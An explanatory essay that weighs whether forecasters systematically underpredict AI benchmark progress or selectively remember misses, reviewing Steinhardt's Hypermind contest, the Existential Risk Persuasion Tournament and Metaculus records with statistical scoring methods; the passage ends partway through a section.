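# Whether AI Benchmark Progress Is Systematically Underpredicted or Selectively Remembered

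## What does it mean to say that AI benchmark progress is underpredicted?

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare AI systems on the same tasks. The tasks might be photographs to label, exam questions to answer, or software bugs to fix. The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score any system has reached by a given date.

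Karnofsky (2025) traces benchmark scores over time in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, a policy article for the Carnegie Endowment. In 2010, the first year of the ImageNet challenge, a photograph-labelling contest, the best system mislabelled 28.2% of the images. By 2015 the best system made fewer errors than the stronger of two human annotators, who had mislabelled 5.1%. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, and researchers then usually write a harder one. This can happen quickly. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was obsolete about a year after its release, and AI systems passed the human score on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, within two years.

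A forecasting question names a benchmark, a date and the rules for settling the answer, which forecasters call resolving the question. For example, a survey that AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress, ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 asked its 421 respondents, "What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?" SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and the best score when the survey opened was 55%. Only first attempts counted. OpenAI announced 71.7% for its o3 model while the survey was open, but that was the best of five attempts. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the score did not qualify because a working engineer cannot check five repairs against the hidden tests and submit the one that passes.

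AI benchmark progress is underpredicted when the result is higher than the median forecast, and overpredicted when it is lower. For a single forecaster, the median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of; for a group, it is the middle of the members' forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a question on which the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%, so the respondents overpredicted progress. Many people who write about AI believe that progress is usually underpredicted.

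### The claim, and the reply that the misses are picked

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that most people in 2021 were "systematically and severely underestimating progress in language models", the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They added that experts had since improved at predicting benchmark scores but would probably be surprised again. Karnofsky concluded that governments could no longer count on AI having stable limitations, because AI systems had matched humans on many new tests "much faster than expected".

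The claim reached a general audience in September 2025 through Vox's article *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress*, whose full headline ends with the words "They were all wrong." The tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The newest and broadest version of the claim is in Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and Todd himself.

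Few people dispute the famous misses, but some argue that they are a poor sample because people retell the forecasts that were too low and forget those that were accurate or too high. Cotra's own record shows how easily that could happen, since only one of two candid posts has a headline that fits the popular story. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence about the "conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress" and reported having done the opposite, with forecasts for 2025 that were too high on nearly every benchmark. Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discussed a forecast that still had ten months to run.

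Ten years ago, the received view was instead that AI had always been over-hyped, so current projections were probably too optimistic as well. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources and found that the over-optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but that the best-known quotations exaggerated it. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings or face-to-face service. A 1970 *Life* article quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied ever having said it. These cases don't establish whether today's stories are exaggerated too, but they do suggest that famous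 examples are a weak substitute for the full record.

Another objection, which Karnofsky concedes, is that people tend to build benchmarks on which scores are likely to rise, because tests that are easy or out of reach for existing systems give dull results. This seems right, but it explains fast progress better than underprediction, because forecasters can know how people build benchmarks and raise their forecasts accordingly.

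### Four claims under one name

"Forecasters underestimate AI" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

In the plainest sense, AI benchmark progress is underpredicted if median forecasts are too low, so that across many questions clearly more than half of the outcomes land above the median forecast. The word "systematically" in Cotra and Piper's essay implies this kind of bias, a tendency to miss in one direction.

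Forecasters can also be overconfident, giving ranges that are too narrow. Outcomes then fall outside the ranges too often, both above and below, and someone who hears only about the ones above will mistake overconfidence for a bias toward underprediction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports some evidence of overconfidence on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. When an outcome fell below the median of the pooled forecast, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile (the value the forecast gave a 90% chance of exceeding) than between the 10th and the 50th. If the ranges were well calibrated, only one in five of those outcomes would be below the 10th percentile.

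Perhaps only some groups of forecasters predict too little progress, so a finding about "forecasters" may depend a good deal on who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that respondents underestimated AI progress, "especially superforecasters", who are generalists with a strong record in earlier tournaments. Todd similarly places superforecasters and the public furthest below the outcomes, with AI experts closer and the leaders of AI companies slightly too optimistic. Half of the respondents to the AI Digest survey expected machines that outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and Epoch AI judged their median forecasts of benchmark scores mostly accurate.

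The fourth possibility is that AI progress exceeds forecasts on only some kinds of task. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning experts in 2016. According to Cotra and Piper, AI then progressed faster than the experts had expected in language and programming, but more slowly in games and robotics. Work outside the test setting may be another exception. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that influential forecasts greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google. Naam could be right even if benchmark scores beat every forecast, because he disputes what the scores imply for real work.

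### How to measure a miss

The simplest measure is the signed error, which is the outcome minus the median forecast, in the benchmark's own points. A positive number means progress was underpredicted. Where a lower score is better, as with error rates, the scorer flips the sign. On SWE-bench Verified, the outcome was 80.9 and the median forecast was 88, so the signed error was −7.1 points, meaning progress was overpredicted.

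A percentage point does not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on a benchmark's scale. Todd attributes some forecasts that were too low to overlooking this. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

The pace ratio compares gains instead:

pace ratio = (outcome − starting score) ÷ (median forecast − starting score)

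If the ratio of actual to predicted gain is above 1, progress was faster than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, the best systems gained 25.9 percentage points against a predicted 33, a ratio of 0.78. But the ratio depends heavily on the starting score. Epoch AI lists o3's result of 71.7% beside the official 55%, and starting from 71.7% lowers the ratio to 0.56.

An average of several ratios also depends on how they are grouped. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) uses a similar multiplier to grade the project's own forecasts in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI development. Its headline figure, an average over categories, is that events moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%, largely because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power.

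Neither measure accounts for how confident the forecaster was. The outcome percentile does, by giving the share of the forecast's probability that lay below the actual result. In mid-2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, registered year-ahead forecasts for two benchmarks: MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions. The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. His median forecast was therefore slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU, but both outcomes fell within the middle half of the range he predicted.

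Over many questions, a good forecaster's outcome percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. They crowd toward 100 if the forecaster's medians are too low and pile up at both ends if the ranges are too narrow. The outcome percentile is therefore the best of the three measures for telling bias from overconfidence, but it requires a full distribution, and many surveys collect only a single number.

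A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. The best score on a benchmark is 40%. For the end of next year, a forecaster gives a median of 60% and a 90th percentile of 80%, meaning a one-in-ten chance of a score above 80%. The actual score turns out to be 75%.

The signed error is +15 points and the pace ratio is 35 ÷ 20, or 1.75, so progress was 75% greater than predicted. But the outcome percentile is only about 80 (the exact figure depends on the shape of the forecast between the two stated points). The forecast underpredicted progress but did not fail, because a well-calibrated forecaster should see an outcome at least that high roughly one time in five.

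One question also cannot show that a forecaster isn't underpredicting progress. Suppose the same forecaster answers ten such questions, and nine of the outcomes land between the median and the 90th percentile. Each outcome is unremarkable alone, but together they strongly suggest that the medians are too low.

### The sign test

The simplest check is the sign test, which counts how many outcomes land above the median forecast. If a median forecast is unbiased, the outcome is as likely to land above it as below it, so the chance that all outcomes land above on *n* independent questions is (1/2)ⁿ. Even without bias, four out of four happens 1 time in 16, or about 6% of the time, and five out of five happens 1 time in 32. For the forecaster with ten questions, the chance of nine or more above the median is 11 in 1,024, about 1%.

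The Vox headline rested, roughly, on four underpredictions out of four. The Forecasting Research Institute reported faster progress than forecasters had expected on three benchmarks and on the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the sign test alone, that result is only suggestive. It is weaker evidence if the questions are not independent, and they can hardly be independent when one strong new model may raise several scores at once.

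The sign test also doesn't measure the size of a miss. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest tasks, the median forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%. The test counts both as "above", so it could suggest bias when many forecasts were only slightly too low, or make a few very large misses look like chance. The test works best alongside the outcome percentiles.

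The 1 in 16 figure holds only if someone chose the four questions before knowing the answers. A person who looks through sixteen unrelated sets of four unbiased forecasts has about a 64% chance of finding at least one set in which every outcome was above its forecast median.

### What evidence would count

The strongest evidence of a real bias would come from a list of questions fixed in advance, with every resolved question scored, including the ones nobody talks about. If forecasters systematically underpredict progress, the outcome percentiles on that list would cluster near 100, and would keep doing so in later years, even among forecasters who knew about the earlier misses. If the percentiles are spread evenly once the forgotten questions are included, the claim of a general bias fails, however striking the remembered cases are. Clusters at both ends would suggest overconfidence.

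The choice of questions can mislead in both directions, though. Prieto scored 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament and found no bias overall, but forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, while forecasts of computing power and the number of research papers were too high. Prieto doubted that some of the other questions had much to do with AI progress; one concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. Adding such questions can hide a real bias in benchmark forecasts, and leaving out dull benchmark questions can make forecasts look biased when they aren't.

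In a 2023 comment on *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a Metaculus employee asked how likely the benchmark result was to be "a statistical artefact" and how likely to be a lasting bias. The employee suggested waiting until a comparable number of new benchmark questions had resolved, then looking only at those. Forecasters have since made many predictions for 2025 and 2026, after the belief that they underpredict progress had become common, and those predictions come close to the test the employee proposed.

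## Where does the belief that forecasters aim too low come from?

Two forecasting contests did most to make the belief popular. Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, set up the first in 2021, and the second was the XPT, the 2022 tournament behind the Vox headline. In both, forecasters gave probabilities for future benchmark scores, and AI systems then mostly did better than the forecasters had expected. Writers still rely on these results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting methods, cites Steinhardt's contest for the finding that both AI experts and superforecasters "systematically underestimated progress".

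### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt's group ran its contest on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money by giving accurate probabilities. Starting in August 2021, participants predicted the state of the art on four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, tests image classifiers on photographs altered slightly to fool them, so it measures robustness rather than raw ability. Two other questions were about how much computing power countries and organisations would use.

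Each of the six questions had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four deadlines, with the most money on the last. Only $3,000 of the $30,000 total was for 2022. About 60 to 70 people took part, so if the questions shared the 2022 money equally, that year's prizes averaged less than $10 per participant on each question.

The results for June 2022 were:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Best score | Signed error (points) |
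|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Three of the four outcomes were above the median forecast. With unbiased forecasts, three or more out of four would be above it 5 times in 16, so the direction of the misses proves very little. Their size is better evidence, because the outcomes for MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% ranges. If those ranges had been well calibrated and the questions independent, two or more outcomes would fall outside them only about 5% of the time. The other two outcomes were some way from the middle of the forecasts, but forecasters had given scores like those a real chance.

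Steinhardt was worried by the one benchmark where progress fell short of the forecast, because it suggested that AI systems were becoming more capable faster than they were becoming safe. People tend to leave that benchmark out when they retell the story. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes the contest as covering "two challenging benchmarks", MATH and MMLU, which are the two with the large underpredictions.

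### The day that decided the MATH result

The record on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced it in *Minerva* on June 30, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* how they reached the score. They further trained PaLM, Google's general-purpose language model, on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics, keeping the formulas that ordinary data cleaning often strips out. This raised the share of MATH problems that the largest version solved from 8.8% to 33.6% when it gave one answer to each problem. The score rose to 50.3% when the team had the model produce 64 answers to each problem and submit the most common one. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong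 but usually few ways to get it right, so the correct answers tend to agree.

Before Minerva, the best published score on MATH was 6.9%, set in March 2021, before the contest opened. If the question had resolved on June 29, the median forecast of 12.7% would have been 5.8 points too high, and the pace ratio would have been zero because the published record had not moved. One day later, the ratio was 43.4 ÷ 5.8, or about 7.5. Resolving the question a day earlier would therefore have turned the best-known underprediction in AI forecasting into an overprediction, and the contest would have had two forecasts that were too low and two that were too high.

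The median forecast was too low even for a model that already existed, so the forecasters' error was not just bad luck. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, an OpenAI model that was already open to the public, and it solved 19.1% of the problems, well above the median forecast. The contest only counted results reported in a paper or through a laboratory's official channels, and nobody had published such a score for the full benchmark, though another team had tried the model on 90 of the problems. The official record of 6.9% was therefore well below what existing systems could do on June 29.

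The later deadlines are a better test than either day in June. In 2021, the forecasters' median predictions for MATH were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, already more than 17 points above the forecast for 2025. By 2025, the best models were solving over 97% of a 500-problem selection from MATH, which researchers had adopted because the full benchmark was saturated. If Google had published Minerva a day or even several months later, the conclusion would have changed for one MATH deadline, but the forecasts for the other three would still have been far too low.

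The story of the miss began to spread almost at once. On July 2, a member of the Google team posted a message titled *Minerva* to an online forum (Wu, 2022). It put the MATH score first among the model's achievements and described it as "predicted to happen in 2025". This was fair, since the forecast for June 2025 was less than two points higher than Minerva's score. Steinhardt had found even that forecast hard to believe when he first saw it in 2021.

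### Was the contest itself at fault?

Hypermind's software may have distorted the forecasts. It restricted the distributions people could enter, and on some questions it capped how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, wanted to make all of his forecasts substantially wider and complained that the limits seemed arbitrary. A cap like this makes forecasters look overconfident when they aren't, so it weakens the evidence from the two outcomes that fell outside the 90% ranges.

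The cap probably mattered for MMLU. Lifland later estimated about a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range without it. On MATH, he had not used the full width that the software allowed. He thought he would have given more weight to high scores with a more flexible interface, but he was still 90% sure that the result of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile. The cap can't explain the low medians, because forecasters could put the middle of a forecast wherever they wanted. Lifland had expected slower progress than the crowd on every question about the speed of progress.

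Another objection is that the forecasters were not very good, or that the prizes were too small for them to try hard. Steinhardt came to suspect something like this. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its strong record and interest in AI. The group predicted the best MATH score in 2026, using a tool that did not limit how wide the forecast could be. It gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be higher than 50.3%, which Minerva reached in 2022.

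The Samotsvety forecast is fairly strong evidence that the MATH miss was not due only to Hypermind's software or low pay. But it concerned the same benchmark and missed the same jump, so it is not a second, independent case of underprediction.

There is much less evidence that AI researchers did even worse than the forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* states this as a fact, but no researchers are known to have registered numerical forecasts in 2021. Steinhardt had inferred the claim from his own surprise at how much progress the forecasters predicted and his sense that most of his colleagues expected less progress than he did. When his group released MATH, for example, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI systems could do. Steinhardt (2023) explained in *AI forecasting two years in* that the expert "forecasts" he'd had in mind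 came from informal hallway conversations, and that experts did better once they had to give numbers and had a small financial incentive to be accurate.

### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt decided to make his own forecasts. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the reasoning, which came out of a one-hour exercise with his research group.

For MATH, the group first extrapolated the trend. The record had risen by roughly 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that pace would take it to about 85%. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after the first big jump, so they assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. They also listed possible improvements to Minerva and guessed what each might add, such as 8 points from a better way of choosing among the model's many answers and perhaps 5 from more training on mathematics. This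 also gave 71%, provided that some large organisation made the attempt. They put the chance of no significant progress at 12%. Steinhardt then raised his median to 73%, partly because the Metaculus median was 74%.

For MMLU, he noticed that two existing models had different strengths. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics exams, which make up a third of the total. A single model that matched the better of the two on every subject would score about 74.2%. He then added a year of further improvement, allowed for the chance that no new leading model would appear, and arrived at a median forecast of 82%.

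The Hypermind forecasters had updated too, but not by nearly as much:

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind median for June 2023 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median for June 2023 | 73% | 82% |
| Best score, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The outcomes fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts, and the Metaculus forecasts were similar. Hypermind's medians were too low on both benchmarks, and the MMLU result was again far outside the predicted range. Progress on MMLU was almost four times what Hypermind had predicted.

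The size of that miss is hard to excuse. Hypermind's median of 72.5% was below what Steinhardt had calculated for a simple combination of two models that already existed. He pointed this out publicly in July, and the Hypermind forecasts did not close until August 14. (It is possible that some were old forecasts that nobody had gone back to update; a reader who had taken part in the contest raised this, and also suspected that the display of current scores had pulled less informed participants downward.)

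The Metaculus crowd got these two questions about right, while the Hypermind crowd underpredicted badly. Both faced the same benchmarks and deadline, and Hypermind had four more weeks of information, so at least some of the underprediction came from who was answering rather than from AI being unpredictable. *AI forecasting two years in* ranks Metaculus and Steinhardt first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The ranking is tentative because it rests on two benchmarks and because the XPT had not asked about 2023, so Steinhardt had to judge its participants by whether their forecasts for 2024 still looked plausible.

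The verdict on MATH again depended on details of timing and rules. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper, reported the 69.6% score and another about ten points higher that used a better method of selecting answers. The higher score did not count because the method relied on training data that the contest excluded. If it had counted, Steinhardt's forecast would have been too low on both benchmarks. Within weeks of the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3%, at about the 80th percentile of his forecast. Readers disagreed about whether such a system should count, since mathematics contests often forbid calculators.

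In 2022, a single day turned the MATH forecast from an overprediction into an underprediction, and in 2023 an eligibility rule did roughly the opposite, so the sign of either result is weak evidence. The change in the size of the error is more informative. It fell from 37.6 points for the Hypermind crowd in the first year to 3.4 points for Steinhardt in the second, though some of that improvement was surely easier because there was no second jump like Minerva's.

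The second-year scoring covers only MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt called them the two most notable of the four benchmarks, which is a sensible reason to concentrate on them, but they were also the two on which forecasters had been furthest off. The scoring omits video recognition, where the first forecast was nearly right, and adversarial CIFAR-10, where it was too high.

Later accounts have simplified the second year's results further. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that forecasters "again underestimated progress" and gives Steinhardt's result for MATH as an example, although his median forecast was slightly too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is more accurate, reporting that Metaculus and Steinhardt were the best calibrated and that superforecasters continued to predict too little progress. But it supports its general statement about 2021 to 2023 with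 Steinhardt's phrase about the "far right tail", which he had applied only to the first year. Steinhardt seems to have seen early that people might draw the wrong conclusions. In the abstract of his 2022 invited talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, he promised to discuss both what people should conclude from the MATH result and what they shouldn't.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

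The XPT was a larger and more careful exercise, and AI benchmarks were a small part of it. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, including pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. The organisers rewarded good arguments as well as accurate forecasts because they wanted to find out whether people who disagreed could persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side moved the other's views much in four months of discussion.

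By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability each group had given to the outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. QuALITY, the only one of the three benchmarks that was not in Steinhardt's contest, tests reading comprehension on long texts.

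| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of these percentages is most naturally read as the chance the group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one or, for the Olympiad, to a gold medal at least that early. A well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many questions. A forecast of 25% doesn't mean the forecaster was 75% wrong, because nobody can put anything close to 100% on a particular score years ahead.

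On that reading, the outcome percentile is 100 minus the number in the table. The QuALITY result was at about the 57th percentile of the experts' forecast, closer to the median than the MMLU result was in Steinhardt's own forecast. MATH and MMLU were at about the 79th and 75th. These forecasts were too low, but not badly wrong, so the Vox headline that the experts "were all wrong" is unfair to them. It fits the superforecasters better, since the four outcomes were at about the 80th, 91st, 93rd and 98th percentiles of their forecasts.

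If the forecasts were well calibrated and the four questions were independent, an average as low as the experts' 24.6% would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and one as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about once in a thousand. But the questions were far from independent. If they were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single observation, and the chances would be roughly 25% and 10%. The true chances are somewhere in between, so the evidence against the superforecasters' calibration is fairly strong, while the experts' results could plausibly be bad luck.

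The MATH forecasts also depended heavily on whether people had heard the latest news. Participants gave initial forecasts in about July 2022 and final ones in about October. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% at almost the same time. *AI forecasting two years in* attributes the low forecast to the superforecasters having missed Minerva, possibly because they were short of time. It suggests that the AI experts may have done better simply because they knew about Minerva.

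The final forecasts were much higher. The experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as the 80.7% Steinhardt predicted around that time. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning "to not underestimate future progress". Even so, the superforecasters remained cautious. In August 2023, with a year of extra information, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% and 30%.

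The largest miss was on the Olympiad, where the experts were not much better than the superforecasters. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, though none of them solved the sixth and typically hardest problem. *Hurtling through 2026*, an essay that checks a set of AI predictions, reports that several systems had perfect scores of 42 out of 42 a year later. The Metaculus crowd also expected a gold medal too late. After the Minerva result in 2022, it shortened its estimate from ten years to seven, but the gold came in three. Good forecasts for MATH and MMLU evidently didn't guarantee a good forecast for a harder kind of mathematics.

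### What the same people predicted about other things

The four AI results are among 38 resolved questions, and the others do not show that forecasters are too cautious about technology in general. Forecasters were much too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

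In both AI and green technology, the experts expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' in AI and less accurate in green technology. The AI experts may well have had better information, likely including knowledge of Minerva. But some of their advantage could come from specialists generally expecting a lot from their own field, which happened to be right for AI, and two fields are too few to tell whether it did.

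The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

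The simple rules did well overall partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Their success therefore doesn't show that forecasters should just have extended the trend on AI benchmarks. MATH was a different kind of question. In June 2022, just before Minerva, the published trend was flat, and extending it would have given 6.9%. In July, continuing at 2.9 points a month until mid-2024 would have given about 120%. Forecasters had to judge when a trend would start and when it would slow, and a simple rule does not help much with either.

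The superforecasters underpredicted AI progress so badly that it is natural to wonder whether they also underestimate the danger from AI. Karger and colleagues found that specialists were more worried than superforecasters about long-run threats, above all from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the participants with the best short-run record held different views about risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. But that check covered accuracy on every kind of question, so it can't rule out a link with accuracy on AI in particular.

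## What do the records show when every resolved question is counted?

The misses on MATH and the Mathematical Olympiad show how wrong forecasters can be, but measuring how often they are wrong requires scoring a complete set of questions, including the unremarkable ones. By 2023 several people had done this, using questions from Metaculus and the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers. Most of these sets show little overall bias in either direction, though forecasters predicted too low on benchmarks and too high on several other things.

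### Metaculus up to 2021

The earliest of these counts, from July 2021, started from 259 Metaculus questions about AI, of which 64 had usable answers. Prieto, who scored a later set, summarises the 2021 count as finding weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred.

The count used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through the time each question was open. The answer is often obvious near the end, so later forecasts would make the crowd look better at predicting than it was.

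Forty-one of the questions asked whether some development would happen by a given date, usually within a few months. The crowd's probabilities added up to about 17.5 expected developments, counting a 30% chance as 0.3 of a development, and 11 happened. If the probabilities were right and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would happen only about 2.5% of the time.

That figure overstates the evidence, because the outcomes were probably correlated. One strong new model can make several questions resolve yes, and a few months without one can make several resolve no, so the total varies more than it would if the questions were independent. Even an average correlation of 0.1 raises the chance of 11 or fewer from 2.5% to roughly one in six. The result also depends on which forecasts are used. With forecasts from the more cautious end of the crowd (the 25th percentile on each question), the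 expected number falls to 13.65, and a total of 11 or fewer would not be unusual.

Some questions resolved "no" for reasons that had little to do with technical difficulty. Sometimes nobody seemed to have tried to improve the score. In another case, a system met the technical requirements, but the rules also required submitting the result to a journal, and nobody did. Forecasters may not have allowed enough for the chance that nobody would do the work or report it in the required form.

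Another 16 questions asked for a number, such as a benchmark score or a count of papers. Eight outcomes showed faster progress than the crowd's median and eight showed slower progress, so there was no sign of bias. But the crowd's ranges were much too narrow. Half of the outcomes should have fallen between the forecast's 25th and 75th percentiles, and only 2 of the 16 did. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions independent, two or fewer would fall there about once in 500 tries. Both were counts of research papers, which are easy to extrapolate. People who remembered only the eight fast outcomes would remember many surprises, most of them large.

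### Counting the questions that are still open

The remaining 41 questions were about when something would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast and five of those before the forecast's 25th percentile. On its face, this is the strongest evidence of underprediction in the count.

A record of resolved questions about dates is almost worthless on its own as evidence that forecasters underpredict progress, because these questions resolve only when the event happens. Suppose forecasters make unbiased predictions of when 40 events will happen over the next 20 years. After two years, the few events that have happened will mostly be ones that came earlier than forecast. Questions about the events that will come later than forecast are still open, so they haven't been scored.

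The correction is to include all 41 questions and ask how many should have resolved by July 2021 according to the forecasts:

| Forecast chance of having resolved by July 2021 | Questions | Actually resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

Across the 11 questions in the first three rows, the crowd expected between five and six of the events to happen, even with every probability set at the bottom of its band, and four did. The same set of questions that seemed to show six early arrivals out of seven now suggests that events were running slightly late.

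This is weak evidence too. One of the unresolved questions in the top row arguably should have resolved already, which would make the count five out of 11 and close most of the gap. The bottom row is hard to use because a forecast of "under 25%" could mean 20% or almost zero, so three events out of 30 could be fewer or more than forecast.

Many questions were also overdue because nobody had got round to resolving them. One person who had written many of them promised to resolve up to 40 within weeks, but 18 months later had not done so. Even a count of every resolved question therefore depends on which questions people took the time to resolve.

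### The AI Progress Tournament

The tournament that Prieto scored is better evidence on bias. Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019, and it offered prize money for forecasts made six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Almost all of them asked for a value on a fixed date, so faster progress did not make a question more likely to resolve early. This mostly avoids the problem with date questions.

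Prieto calculated the percentile at which each outcome fell in Metaculus's weighted forecast when the question closed. He reversed the percentiles for benchmarks where a lower score is better, such as perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text), so that a high percentile always meant faster progress than forecast.

A standard statistical test detected no departure from an even spread of percentiles across all 69 questions. But it could easily have missed a modest bias, because with 69 independent questions the average percentile has to be about seven points from 50 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

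The forecasts showed no overall bias because they were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing hardware and paper counts, and these errors offset each other. Economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, came in slightly below forecast, but chance could explain the difference. The difference in forecast error between benchmarks and the other types of question was statistically significant, though this was less certain for economic measures.

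Prieto had doubts about the idea that AI gets better at tests faster than people expect while its effects on the world lag behind, and his doubts seem well founded. Besides the supercomputer ranking, he questioned the counts of new papers, which over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. The largest misses on computing came from a jump in graphics card prices, probably caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Forecasters who didn't foresee that jump misjudged the chip market, which isn't clear evidence that they misjudged AI.

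The benchmark result has fewer problems of this kind. Prieto looked for near misses among the biggest surprises and found none that depended on a paper published the day before the deadline, as the first MATH question did. But most of the forecasts came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence of how people forecast once AI was getting wide attention. The benchmark questions also overlapped in time, and the same few models may have produced several of the scores.

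A smaller Metaculus set from late 2019 and early 2020 offers a partial check. Its forecasters were a mix of the site's best performers and AI safety experts. Prieto found no bias in their forecasts on the 34 questions that had resolved. There were too few questions to split by type, so they can't be used to test the result on benchmarks.

### Were the forecasts any good?

A forecaster who gives every question a wide range around a sensible midpoint will show no bias but tell you very little.

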